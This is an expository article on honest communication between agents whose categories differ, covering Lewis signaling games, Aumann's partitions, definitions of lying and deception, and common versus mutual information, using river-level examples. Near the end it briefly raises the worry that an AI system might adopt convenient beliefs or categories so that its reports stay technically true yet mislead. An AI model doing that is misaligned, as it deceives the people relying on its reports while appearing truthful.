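# Truthful communication between agents that divide the world into different categories

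## States, categories and signals

Communication between agents with different categories is a problem in game theory and the philosophy of language. It arises when one agent knows something that another wants to know, but the two sort the possible situations differently, so that none of one agent's words match the other's. For example, a soil scientist divides farmland into clay, loam and sand, while a tax office divides it into arable, pasture and woodland. The scientist may be able to tell the office a lot about a field, but not by replacing a soil label with a land-use label. The problem has become practical with AI systems, which may have to report to people whose concepts are coarser than their own.

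Most of the tools for studying this problem come from signaling games and information theory. The philosopher David Lewis introduced signaling games in 1969 to explain how words could get their meanings by convention. Two decades earlier, the mathematician Claude Shannon had founded information theory, which measures how much a message reduces uncertainty. Planer and Godfrey-Smith argue in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* that the two theories complement each other. Shannon assumed that people wanted to communicate and worked out what the channel between them had to be like, while Lewis assumed a working channel and asked why anyone would want to send or receive messages through it. Describing agents who divide the world into different categories requires a third tool, the partition.

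### Partitions and how to compare them

A state is one way the relevant part of the world could be, specified in as much detail as the purpose requires. If the only question is whether an army will come by land or by sea, two states are enough. A claim about the world is the set of states in which it is true.

A partition divides the states into categories so that each state belongs to exactly one. An agent's partition groups together the states the agent treats as the same. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* entry, three diners at a barbecue, Cathy, Jennifer and Mark, may each have a clean or a messy face, which makes eight states. Cathy sees the other two faces but not her own, so her partition has four categories of two states each. Suppose the cook always speaks up if at least one face is messy. When Jennifer and Mark are both clean, Cathy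 can tell whether her own face is messy from whether the cook speaks, so that category splits in two. The other three stay the same. Her new partition has five categories and is finer than the old one, meaning that each of its categories lies inside a single category of the old, coarser partition.

Two partitions often differ without either being finer than the other. Suppose the states are six equally likely river levels, numbered 1 to 6. A sender observes the river but can tell only whether the level is in {1,2}, {3,4} or {5,6}. A receiver, who observes nothing, has two words, "low" for {1,2,3} and "high" for {4,5,6}. Each agent knows how the other sorts the states. The sender's categories {1,2} and {5,6} each lie wholly inside one of the receiver's, so the sender knows which word applies. But {3,4} is a straddling category, because state 3 is low and state 4 is high.

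| Partition | Categories |
|---|---|
| Sender | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} |
| Receiver | {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} |
| Common refinement | {1,2}, {3}, {4}, {5,6} |
| Common coarsening | {1,2,3,4,5,6} |

The common refinement is the coarsest partition that is finer than both the sender's and the receiver's. It describes what someone would know if they had the sender's observation and also knew which of the receiver's words was true. Nobody in the example has both pieces of information, but someone who observed {3,4} and knew that "low" was true would know that the state was 3.

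The common coarsening is the finest partition that is coarser than both, and its categories are the ones that both vocabularies can state exactly. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) gives a test for finding it that uses chains of overlapping categories. States connected by such a chain must share a category in the common coarsening. From state 1, the receiver's category {1,2,3} leads to 3, the sender's {3,4} leads from 3 to 4, and the receiver's {4,5,6} leads from 4 to 5 and 6. The chain connects all six states, so the common coarsening has only one category. The only thing both agents can state exactly is that the river is at some level.

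Moving the receiver's boundary by one state is enough to overturn this harsh result. If "low" covers {1,2} and "high" covers {3,4,5,6}, the sender's partition is finer than the receiver's, so the common coarsening is the receiver's own partition and the sender always knows which word is true. Even in the original example, the sender is unsure which word is true in only a third of cases. The common coarsening therefore shows what can be communicated without any loss, but it is a poor guide to how much can be communicated when some loss is tolerable.

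Aumann used the construction for a different purpose. His partitions describe what people know, and he used them to define when a fact is common knowledge, meaning that both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state that the common coarsening puts in the same category as the true state. From this Aumann proved that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their revised probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those revised probabilities must be equal.

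The result can fail when one person's category straddles two of the other's. Aumann's own counterexample has four equally likely states, a, b, c and d. The first person can tell {a,b} from {c,d}, and the second can tell {a,b,c} from {d}. They each estimate the probability that the state is a or d. Suppose the state is a. The first person's estimate is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each knows the other's estimate. But the second person cannot rule out c, and in c the first would know only that the state is c or d, and so would not know whether the second's estimate was 1/3 or 1. Both people therefore know both estimates, which differ, but the estimates are not common knowledge.

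Aumann also assumed that the two people know each other's partitions. He argued that this loses no generality, because a full description of a state already includes how each person gets information in it. This is formally correct, but it means that representing an agent who is unsure how the other sorts the world requires more states than the six above.

### The Lewis signaling game

*Signals* (Skyrms 2008) describes Lewis's game, in which nature picks a state at random and the sender observes it and sends a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Each state has exactly one right act, and both players get the same payoff, positive if the act is right and zero if it is wrong. The signals have no meaning before play begins.

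The stock illustration is Paul Revere's ride. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston sees whether the British are coming by land or by sea and hangs one lantern or two in the belfry. Revere sees the lanterns and prepares a defense. Suppose that the two routes are equally likely and that both men get 1 if the defense fits the attack and 0 if not. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, consider two plans for each man, in which the sexton uses different lanterns for different routes and Revere responds differently to them. Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, adds the plans that ignore the state or the signal, which makes four apiece. The average payoffs are these:

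| Sexton's plan | Revere: one means land, two means sea | Revere: one means sea, two means land | Revere: always defend land | Revere: always defend sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One if by land, two if by sea | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two if by land, one if by sea | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always one lantern | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always two lanterns | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither agent gains by changing its own while the other's stays the same. The two pairs with a payoff of 1 are equilibria, and Lewis called them signaling systems. The payoffs favor neither one, which makes the code a convention. It works because each man expects the other to follow it, and the reverse code would have worked as well. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view in philosophy, but argues that one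 person can also have conventions, between past and future selves.

The four pairs in the bottom right corner are also equilibria. For example, suppose the sexton always hangs one lantern and Revere always defends the land route. Neither can do better by changing alone, because Revere would ignore informative lanterns and would learn nothing by watching uninformative ones. In these equilibria, which game theorists call babbling, the message never changes what the receiver believes. In an informative equilibrium, it does. Babbling may do little harm. If the British came by land nine times in ten, Revere could ignore the lanterns and still be right 90% of the time. The table doesn't show whether agents who learn by trial and error escape from babbling.

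With three states, three signals and three acts, there are also equilibria between babbling and a signaling system. Skyrms describes one in which the sender uses the same signal in states 1 and 2, and uses the other two signals as synonyms for state 3. The receiver must guess between the first two acts when it gets the shared signal. If the states are equally likely, the pair succeeds two times in three, compared with one in three for babbling and every time for a signaling system. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, provided the sender uses both synonyms and the receiver varies its guess. The sender can distinguish all three states and has enough signals to give each its own, so a coarse message doesn't prove that the sender has coarse categories.

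Lepore and Stone point out that one lantern means "the British are coming by land" just as much as it means "prepare the land defenses". In *Language Barriers*, Blume and Board (2009) call the set of states a message indicates its indicative meaning, and the action it induces its imperative meaning. Both meanings come from the players' strategies. The receiver's words in the river example, however, have meanings before play begins. "Low", for instance, stands for {1,2,3}. This is its conventional meaning, and it can differ from the set of states in which a sender actually uses the word.

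### Four senses of "different categories"

Two agents can have different categories in at least four senses, and the remedy for one may be useless for another.

An agent may be unable to observe a difference. The sender by the river cannot tell 3 from 4, and a larger vocabulary would not help it do so. Partitions like those Aumann used can represent this limit when applied to what the sender sees. Skyrms has a version with two senders who observe different partitions. One monkey sees that there is a snake or a leopard, another sees that there is no snake, and a third that hears both calls would do well to take the action that evades leopards. By combining the calls, the receiver gets a finer partition than either sender has.

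An agent may observe the state accurately but lack the words to describe it. Blume and Board's *Language Barriers* (2013) models this case. It defines an agent's language competence as the set of messages the agent can use and understand, and treats this competence as private information. If a sender does not use a word, the receiver therefore cannot be sure whether the state rules the word out or the sender does not have it. The paper finds that communication generally remains possible but can suffer badly, even when both sides know that each has enough words.

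The hardest limit to model is a receiver who can hear a word but lacks the concept for it. In the usual framework, an agent that cannot tell state 3 from state 4 still knows that there are two states and that it cannot tell them apart. An agent without the concept does not know even that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1998 result by Dekel and colleagues that standard models cannot represent such unawareness. A workable substitute is the analogy partition in *Revisiting Games of Incomplete Information with Analogy-Based Expectations* (Jehiel and Koessler, 2008), where a player groups situations together and expects from the other player only the average behavior across each group. This models coarse expectations, which are not quite the same as missing concepts, but it shows that coarseness need not be a handicap, since a receiver's grouping can make it easier for information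 to pass when the two players' interests differ.

Finally, a distinction may not affect an agent's payoff. Skyrms gives a signaling game with three states but only two signals and two acts, where the first act is right in state 1 and the second in state 3. In state 2, the first act has a payoff of 1 − *e* and the second a payoff of *e*. If *e* is below one half, the best code uses one signal for states 1 and 2; if *e* is above one half, it uses one signal for states 2 and 3. Only the payoffs change the boundary here, because the sender's ability to tell the states apart and the number of signals are the same in both cases.

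The senses need separating because explaining a new word has a different effect in each. Suppose the sender by the river coins the word "middle" for {3,4} and explains it. A receiver who merely lacked the word now understands the whole message. A receiver who can think only in terms of low and high will treat "middle" as one or the other, perhaps at random. A receiver who understands the word but has only two acts available, one suited to low water and one to high, will know exactly what the sender knows and still have to guess which to choose. In the example as it stands, the sender is limited by what it can observe and the receiver by its vocabulary.

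### Entropy and mutual information

Partitions show which distinctions survive, but not how much they are worth as information. For that one needs Shannon's measure of uncertainty, entropy. If a variable *X* takes the value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy in bits is

H(*X*) = − Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and *n* equally likely possibilities have log₂ *n* bits. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain, and for a given number of possibilities it is greatest when they are equally likely.

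Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(*X*;*Y*) = H(*X*) − H(*X*|*Y*),

where H(*X*|*Y*) is the entropy of *X* that remains, on average, once *Y* is known. Latham and Roudi (2009), in *Mutual information*, note that it is zero when the variables are independent, which is exactly the situation of a receiver listening to babble.

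Suppose a sender observes one of three equally likely states and uses one signal for states 1 and 2 and another for state 3. Before the signal, the receiver's uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The first signal arrives two-thirds of the time and leaves two equally likely states, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The second arrives the other third of the time and leaves no uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 2/3 of a bit, so the signal carries about 0.92 bits about the state.

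Mutual information does not measure payoffs, however. In the lantern game, the sexton's code carries 1 bit whether Revere reads it correctly or exactly backwards, though reading it backwards leads to the wrong defense every time. Skyrms makes this point against treating the quantity of information as the whole of communication. Mutual information also leaves out the stakes, since 1 bit about the enemy's route counts the same as 1 bit about the color of his coats. But it does come in degrees, whereas the common coarsening gives only all or nothing. In the river example, the straddling category {3,4} keeps the mutual information between the sender's category and the correct word well above zero but below the 1 bit that two equally likely words could carry.

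## What it means to tell the truth across different categories

Suppose the sender by the river sees that the level is 3 or 4, and the receiver asks whether the water is low or high. One of the two words is true, but the sender doesn't know which. Whether each possible reply counts as truthful depends on whose categories it is judged by, and on whether truthfulness is about words or the beliefs they produce.

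### Four standards

Suppose the sender has a word for each of its categories: "bottom" for {1,2}, "middle" for {3,4} and "top" for {5,6}. The most lenient standard requires a message to be true in the sender's terms, which means that the true state belongs to the set the sender uses the message for. "Middle" meets this standard when the true state is 3 or 4. The sender can always meet it, because its words match the differences it can observe. But the standard doesn't limit how badly the receiver may misunderstand. Two agents with a private code can be truthful in this sense even if no outsider could translate any of it.

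The sender could instead say only what it knows to be true in the receiver's terms. The message, as the receiver understands it, must then cover every state the sender cannot rule out. The sender cannot say "low" because the state may be 4, or "high" because it may be 3. A sender who guesses will be right half the time, but only by luck. An AI system that answered questions within the human's own picture of the possible states, or world-model, would be aiming at this standard.

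Another standard requires the message to leave the receiver with no false belief. A receiver has a false belief if it is certain of something untrue, meaning it gives the true state a probability of zero. The sender doesn't know the true state, so it must make sure the receiver rules out neither 3 nor 4.

Under the most restrictive standard, each agent must be able to state the message exactly in its own vocabulary. The message must then stand for one category of the common coarsening, or for several together. In the river example, the only such message is that the river is at some level.

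Here is how four possible replies fare when the sender has seen {3,4} and the receiver takes words at face value:

| Reply | True in the sender's terms | Known to be true in the receiver's terms | Leaves no false belief | Exact in both vocabularies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Middle", without explanation | Yes | No, the receiver has no such word | Only if the receiver doesn't take it for "low" or "high" | No |
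| "Low" | The sender has no such word | No | Only if the state is 3 | No |
| "Low or high" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I can't tell whether it's low or high" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if both have words for what the sender knows |

The last reply is by far the most useful. The receiver knows how the sender sorts the levels, so it can work out that the sender saw {3,4}, because a sender who had seen {1,2} or {5,6} would have known which word applied. The receiver therefore learns everything the sender knows, even though the reply has no word for the middle levels. For this to work, both agents need words for knowing and not knowing, which the two river vocabularies lack. The receiver must also be able to think of {3,4} as a possibility. If it can think only in terms of low and high, it will conclude only that the chances are even, which it already believed.

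A message can meet the most restrictive standard and still mislead. Suppose the sender has seen that the level is in {1,2} but says "low or high". The words are true, the sender knows it, and both agents can state them exactly. But a receiver who expects a helpful answer will infer that the sender couldn't tell which, and will wrongly conclude that the level is 3 or 4.

### Why equilibrium cannot define a lie

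All four standards rely on conventional meanings, which the signals in Lewis's game don't have. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* illustrates the problem using a speaker who says "dog" while pointing to a dog four times in five and to a tree the fifth time. A child who hears this could conclude either that "dog" means a dog and the speaker sometimes lies, or that "dog" means "a dog with probability 0.8 and a tree with probability 0.2" and the speaker has never said anything false. The signaling game favors the second conclusion.

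If a message means the set of states in which the sender sends it, the true state always belongs to that set when the message is sent. Every message is then true by definition, so nobody can lie.

*Meaning in Communication Games* (Blume, 2022) distinguishes a word's semantic meaning, which is set by convention, from its meaning in use, which comes from the players' strategies. Equilibrium determines very little about which words go with which uses, because a reversed code works just as well, as it did with the lanterns. Suppose the sender by the river says "high" when it sees {1,2} and "low" when it sees {5,6}, and the receiver understands this code. The sender is then dishonest only because of the words' conventional meanings.

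*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) proves two results about cheap talk, in which messages affect payoffs only through what the receiver does. In any equilibrium where the receiver's action varies, one can relabel the messages so that the sender lies, without changing what the receiver does in each state. And if the language has a word for every set of states, one can relabel the messages of any equilibrium in which no one randomizes so that the sender always tells the truth, though perhaps not all of it. The same behavior can therefore be honest or dishonest, depending on which messages the sender uses. A shared language lets people tell the difference, but it doesn't force anyone to use words in the accepted way.

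Blume models the earlier language as a rule that assigns each message the action the receiver would take if it read the message literally. The sender works out its best message given this rule, then the receiver's best response to that, and so on until the responses stop changing. The words can end up with meanings far from their conventional ones, especially when the two agents are unsure that they share a language.

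In one of Blume's examples, a sender is equally likely to want to express qualified doubt about a scientific claim or a qualified endorsement of it. There is a chance *p* that the receiver will hear an endorsement whatever the sender says. The receiver gets 10 for responding correctly, 0 for responding wrongly and 9 for paying no attention. The sender gets 10 if the receiver responds correctly, 9 if the receiver responds wrongly and 0 if the receiver pays no attention.

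If the sender uses words conventionally, an apparent endorsement is genuine with probability 1/(1 + *p*). Acting on it is worth 10/(1 + *p*) to the receiver, which is less than 9 when *p* exceeds 1/9. The receiver then ignores endorsements. A sender who wants to endorse the claim anticipates this and expresses doubt instead, to get at least some attention. Both kinds of sender now express doubt, so the receiver ignores that too. A modest risk of misunderstanding has therefore ended communication and led half of the senders to say something conventionally false, though nobody believes them.

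### Lying and deceiving

Under Sobel's definition, a message with the accepted meaning "the state is in *A*" is true if *A* contains the true state and a lie otherwise. It is the whole truth only if *A* contains no other state. A message without an accepted meaning is neither true nor a lie, and the receiver would judge an unexplained "middle" this way. The definition does not depend on the speaker's intentions or the listener's reaction.

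These definitions assume that the sender knows the state, but a sender who has seen {3,4} doesn't. Sobel briefly considers such a case, with three states and a sender who has learned only that the state is 1 or 2. By these definitions, "1 or 3" is then true in state 1 and a lie in state 2. Sobel suggests judging the statement against what the sender has observed instead. In the river example, "low" is true at 3 and a lie at 4, so the sender cannot know whether saying it is a lie. Judged against the observation, "low" is wrong in both states, because the sender had no grounds for excluding 4. This agrees with the standard of known truth in the receiver's terms. But "lie" seems too strong, since Sobel informally defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, and the sender thinks "low" is as likely to be true as not.

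There is some evidence that ordinary usage also depends mainly on what the speaker believes. Sobel describes an experiment by Coleman and Kay, who wrote eight stories that differed in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three affected whether people called the statement a lie. The speaker's belief mattered most, and people most often called the statement a lie in the four stories where the speaker believed it was false.

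A ban on saying anything one doesn't know can also do harm. Suppose the sender thinks level 3 is nine times as likely as level 4. A receiver with only the words "low" and "high" might well prefer to hear "low". Sobel makes the same point about a sender who is nearly sure of the state but has no way to express near certainty, so that both sides could gain from a lie. Adding words for probabilities, such as "probably low", solves this problem but creates another, which Sobel leaves open. A forecaster who privately puts the chance of rain at 95% and announces 5% seems to be lying, but neither rain nor dry weather would prove it.

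Deception, unlike lying, depends on what the receiver comes to believe. Sobel's definition compares the message with the others that the sender could have sent. Write μ(· | *m*) for the receiver's probabilities after message *m*. The message is deceptive in state θ if there is another message *n*, which leaves θ possible, such that

μ(· | *m*) = *p* μ(· | *n*) + (1 − *p*) ρ,

where *p* is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a set of probabilities that gives θ no chance at all. In other words, *m* produces the beliefs that *n* would have produced, diluted with beliefs that exclude the truth.

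Suppose the sender who has seen {1,2} says "low or high", and this time the receiver takes the words literally. The receiver gives each level a probability of 1/6. Had the sender said "low", the receiver would have given 1/3 to each of 1, 2 and 3. The receiver's actual beliefs are an equal mixture of that distribution and one spread evenly over 4, 5 and 6, which are all false levels. So "low or high" is deceptive, with *p* = 1/2, although it is true in both vocabularies and leaves the receiver with no false belief. For the sender who has seen {3,4}, one of the receiver's two words would also have brought the receiver closer to the truth, but the sender can't know which, so blaming it for not choosing the right one would be unreasonable.

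The comparison with other messages shows how weak the standard of no false belief is. A receiver that gives the true state one chance in a thousand still meets that standard, because the receiver hasn't ruled out the truth. Requiring certainty of the truth would be too strict, because hardly any message could achieve it. Sobel instead asks whether the sender could have done better. This definition also separates deception from lying. If everyone knows that letters of recommendation exaggerate and discounts them by the right amount, the letters contain lies but don't deceive anyone.

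### One word with two meanings

Two agents may also use the same word for different sets of states, which is harder to notice than using different words. *Ambiguous Language and Common Priors* (Halpern and Kets, 2014) models this by giving all agents the same language but letting each interpret it in its own way. Whether a sentence is true in a state then depends on which agent is interpreting it.

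Their example is a car whose color is burgundy, rosewood or scarlet, depending on the wavelength. (The wavelengths aren't realistic, since light of 400 nanometers is violet, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Two people draw the boundaries of burgundy in different places, and the three possible wavelengths are equally likely:

| Wavelength | First person sees | Second person sees |
|---|---|---|
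| 400 nm | burgundy | rosewood |
| 403 nm | burgundy | burgundy |
| 405 nm | scarlet | burgundy |

Suppose the wavelength is 403, so that both people see a burgundy car, and each is asked how likely it is that the wavelength is between 399 and 404. The first person has narrowed the possibilities to 400 and 403, and says it is certain. The second has narrowed them to 403 and 405, and says the probability is 1/2. They disagree even though they started with the same probabilities, would describe what they saw with the same word, and were asked an unambiguous question.

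Halpern and Kets show that disagreement can survive even when two people are certain that they have received the same information. In a river version, Ann and Bob look at the water and both call it low. Ann uses "low" for levels 1 and 2, and Bob uses it for levels 1, 2 and 3. Each counts both of them as having seen low water exactly when the level is in his or her own range. If the level is 2, both are certain that both have seen low water, yet Ann gives level 3 a probability of 0 and Bob gives it 1/3.

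Ann and Bob lack common belief, which is common knowledge with belief in place of knowledge. Bob thinks the level may be 3, in which case Ann would believe that neither of them had seen low water. Halpern and Kets prove that people with the same starting probabilities and the same signal reach the same conclusions exactly when there is common belief that everyone has received the signal. If everyone interprets words alike, this common belief follows whenever each person believes that everyone has received the signal, but it may not follow if words are ambiguous.

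This undermines an argument that the economist John Harsanyi and later Aumann made, that differences in people's probabilities should come from differences in their information. It also shows that listeners can disagree more when they trust a speaker more. Halpern and Kets imagine a central bank publicly announcing that the economy is "burgeoning". Two listeners both believe that the bank is truthful, but each takes the announcement to be true in his own sense of "burgeoning". One concludes that the economy is in state 1 or 2, the other that it is in state 2 or 3.

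*A logic for reasoning about ambiguity* (Halpern and Kets, 2018) defines one rule of interpretation for speakers who realize that others read a word differently and another for speakers who don't. A speaker who doesn't realize this uses its own meanings to evaluate other people's beliefs. It can speak truthfully by those meanings, think it has met every other standard too, and still mislead. A speaker who does realize it uses the listener's meanings to work out what the listener believes. The paper also proves that labeling each word with its user can remove the ambiguity, so that "low as Ann uses it" and "low as Bob uses it" become two words that everyone interprets alike. Labels would help Ann and Bob, but not the sender who has seen {3,4}, because that sender is limited by what it can observe.

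### Boundaries drawn to mislead

Ann and Bob's categories differ by accident, but a speaker can also choose categories to mislead, and then truth in the speaker's own terms means very little. Suppose a man selling land by the river reports its level every day. Buyers take "low" to mean {1,2,3}. He wants to say "low" more often, so he decides that for him the word also covers 6. All his reports are then true in his terms, but his reports at level 6 are false in the buyers' terms and leave them with a false belief. He would give the same reports at the same levels if he kept the ordinary meaning and lied whenever the level was 6, and buyers who don't know his definition lose as much either way.

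If he publishes his definition, an informed buyer no longer believes anything false. The reports are still much less useful. One way to measure this is by the average squared error of the buyer's best guess at the level:

| What the buyer hears | Average squared error | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.92 | 0 |
| "Low" for {1,2,3}, "high" for {4,5,6} | 0.67 | 1 |
| "Low" for {1,2,3,6}, "high" for {4,5} | 2.42 | 0.92 |

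The seller's categories carry almost as many bits as the ordinary ones, but they reduce error only about a fifth as much because they group the highest water level with the lowest ones. This makes them a bad way to divide the levels for someone who wants to know roughly how high the water is.

One objection is that people also draw boundaries for reasons other than guessing the river's level. Suppose a ferry can't run when the river is very low or very high, so the ferryman calls levels {1,6} "closed" and {2,3,4,5} "open". The average level is 3.5 in both categories, so knowing the category doesn't improve a guess at the level. It is still the right distinction for passengers, who want to predict whether the ferry will run. A town council might draw a boundary for a reason other than prediction, counting level 4 as a flood because it wants to be generous with compensation. The word "flood"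 would then serve mainly to determine who gets paid, and only secondarily to describe the water.

As the reply says, an odd boundary need not be deceptive, but it can still do harm. Someone who uses the council's flood records to decide where to build may choose badly. A reasonable test for deception is whether the boundary would still serve its purpose if everyone knew where it was. The ferryman's and the council's would, but the land seller's works only while buyers are mistaken about it. The test misses some bad behavior. If the land seller is the only source of information about the river, he can publish useless categories and keep buyers ignorant without deceiving them.

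### Honesty as a reason for trust

*Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) defines honesty in terms of trust. On this account, an act is honest toward someone to the extent that it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever the two are doing together, and dishonest to the extent that it gives reasons for distrust. The definition covers keeping promises and playing games by the rules as well as speech.

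Nejati-Mehr and colleagues identify honesty in conversation with the philosopher Paul Grice's Cooperative Principle, which tells speakers to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires. When the purpose is to share information, Grice breaks this down into maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and no more (Quantity), say only what they believe and have adequate evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation) and be clear (Manner). Honesty therefore requires more than Quality, though researchers often equate the two. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues illustrate this with the story of St Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when his persecutors came the other way and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away", he said, and rowed on. He wasn't being honest, even though he believed what he said and had excellent evidence for it.

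This account explains why some of the river sender's replies are better than others. "Low" violates Quality, because the sender lacks the evidence. "Middle" violates Manner if the sender expects the receiver to misunderstand it. "Low or high" violates Quantity, because the sender could easily have said more. "I can't tell whether it's low or high" violates no maxim. Quantity also lets the sender leave things out. A hydrologist who measures the river to the centimeter can honestly tell a walker that it is low, if that is all the walker needs to know. Using the listener's coarser categories becomes dishonest when the speaker drops a distinction that matters for what the listener is trying to do.

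Nejati-Mehr and colleagues add a maxim of their own, Consideration, to account for the stakes. It says that a speaker should not assert something if they have reason to think that the listener, given what is at stake, wouldn't rely on it after seeing the speaker's evidence. In their example, Norma believes it won't rain because she has seen a weather report. She can honestly say so to someone wondering whether to take an umbrella, but she should add a caveat for someone planning a hike that rain would make dangerous. Similarly, a sender who is 90% sure that the river is low might say "low" to someone choosing shoes but should say "probably low" to someone pitching a tent on the bank. The standard of known truth in the receiver's terms would forbid the plain "low" in both cases.

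On this account, honesty also depends on the listener. In another of their examples, Moritz tells two friends to meet at 16:15. Kin knows that he means 16:30 and is saying 16:15 only because Bella is always late. Moritz is therefore honest with Kin and dishonest with Bella in the same sentence. A speaker addressing several people with different categories faces the same problem, and may have to explain the word or speak to them separately.

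Honesty also depends on what the speaker believes about the listener. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe a general who tells her king that they will win a battle because an oracle said so. If the king has lost his faith in oracles without her knowing, she is still being honest. By the same reasoning, a speaker who is innocently mistaken about a listener's categories can mislead the listener and still be honest. But a speaker who knows that the listener's categories are coarser has to anticipate how the listener will understand a word, and at least warn the listener when an important distinction will be lost.

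The account also deals with the land seller. In 2021, Owain Evans and colleagues worried that an AI system allowed to say only what it believes would have an incentive to adopt convenient beliefs. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reply that adopting a belief in order to assert it is part of a longer dishonest act, even if the later assertion is sincere. The same applies to adopting a convenient category.

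The account's weakness is that it depends entirely on the purpose of the conversation, which may be unclear. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues see this as a particular problem for AI systems, because people use the same system as a friend, a research assistant, a legal adviser and a therapist, and each of these should say and leave out different things. They also argue that only something we could appropriately treat as a person can be honest or dishonest. If an AI system is merely a tool, we can ask whether its reports are reliable, but not whether it is honest.

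## How much information can pass between two sets of categories

A sender who sees that the river is at 3 or 4 can report this honestly and still leave the receiver unsure whether the water is low or high. How much the sender can help depends on how much the two sets of categories have in common. One measure counts only what both agents can state exactly. Another counts everything one agent's category reveals about the other's, including evidence that only makes some categories more likely.

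### Statements exact in both vocabularies

Suppose two agents look at the same river and each sees only its own category. Without consulting each other, they each write down a label. The labels must always match, and they should carry as much information as possible. In 1973 the mathematicians Péter Gács and János Körner defined the common information of two variables as the entropy of the best such label. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, write it as

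K(*X*;*Y*) = max H(*W*), subject to *W* = *f*(*X*) = *g*(*Y*),

where *f* and *g* are lookup tables that turn each agent's category into the shared label *W*. The best label names a category of the common coarsening, so common information is the entropy of the common coarsening. In the river example, which has only one such category, exact common statements carry 0 bits.

Karakasis and Saad give a more favorable example, in which two camera systems from different manufacturers label the traffic at a junction. One system uses the label "car", while the other distinguishes sedans from SUVs. The common information excludes this distinction because only one system can make it. The finest labels on which the systems always agree are "light vehicle", "heavy vehicle" and "person". If these three were equally frequent, the common information would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

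Gács and Körner proved that labeling many days of observations at once does no better than labeling each day separately, even if rare mismatches are allowed, as long as the chance of a mismatch has to shrink to zero as the sequence grows, as *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) recounts. Common information is also zero for any two jointly Gaussian variables that are not perfectly correlated. For example, two river gauges with a correlation of 0.99 share about 2.8 bits of mutual information, but no label is certain to match, because any cutoff might fall between the two readings.

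Common information never exceeds mutual information. The two are equal only if the shared label accounts for all the information the agents' categories contain about each other. This is true when "low" covers {1,2} and "high" covers {3,4,5,6}, where both measures are 0.918 bits. The same condition comes up again in the discussion of natural latents.

Like the common coarsening, common information can change abruptly when a boundary moves by one state. Karakasis and Saad describe a looser version by Salamatian and colleagues, which counts one agent's label as shared if the other agent's category leaves at most δ bits of uncertainty about it. In the river example, the sender's category leaves a third of a bit of uncertainty about the receiver's word, so the shared information jumps from 0 bits to 1 bit once δ reaches one third.

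### The mutual-information limit

The information a hint can carry is also limited. Let *S* be the sender's category, *R* the receiver's category that contains the true state, and *M* the message. The receiver starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about *R*. If *S* is {1,2} or {5,6}, it determines *R*. If *S* is {3,4}, which happens a third of the time, the full bit of uncertainty remains. The mutual information I(*R*;*S*) is therefore 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667 bits, which is the most information *M* can carry about *R*.

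No message can tell the receiver more than this about its own categories. The sender has only *S* to go on, perhaps with the help of a coin toss, so anyone who already knew *S* would learn nothing more about *R* from the message. In symbols, I(*R*;*M*|*S*) = 0. Now count the information that *S* and *M* together carry about *R*, starting first with *S* and then with *M*:

I(*R*;*S*) + I(*R*;*M*|*S*) = I(*R*;*M*) + I(*R*;*S*|*M*).

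Since the second term on the left is zero,

I(*R*;*M*) = I(*R*;*S*) − I(*R*;*S*|*M*) ≤ I(*R*;*S*).

The subtracted term is what the sender knew about *R* but the message left out. This result is the data-processing inequality. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) describes it as the usual way to prove impossibility results in information theory. The inequality holds however many words the sender has and whether or not the receiver trusts the sender. A message can exceed this limit only if it draws on something other than *S*, such as a second witness who can tell 3 from 4.

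*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the inequality to a language model in three steps. The model's answer can carry no more information about the correct answer than its internal representation does. The representation can carry no more than the input, and the input can carry no more than the input combined with any context the model doesn't see. Dividing the input's information about the correct answer by the entropy of that answer gives the largest share of the uncertainty that a model of any size could remove, which is two thirds for the sender by the river.

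### Three ways to report the middle levels

Suppose the sender can say "low" or "high" or stay silent, and the receiver knows how the sender uses each option. If the sender stays silent when it sees {3,4}, silence means "I can't tell whether it's low or high", and the report carries the full 0.667 bits.

Now suppose the sender has to choose a word. If it always calls {3,4} "low", the receiver hears "low" two thirds of the time. "Low" is then right three times in four and leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty, while "high" is always right and leaves none. The report carries 1 − (2/3 × 0.811), or 0.459 bits. If the sender instead tosses a coin whenever it sees {3,4}, each word is right five times in six and leaves 0.650 bits of uncertainty, so the report carries only 0.350 bits. Always calling {3,4} "low" does better because it keeps "high" reliable.

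Known truth in the receiver's terms, one of the four standards of truthfulness, rules out both ways of choosing a word. In this example, requiring this standard therefore doesn't reduce the information the receiver gets.

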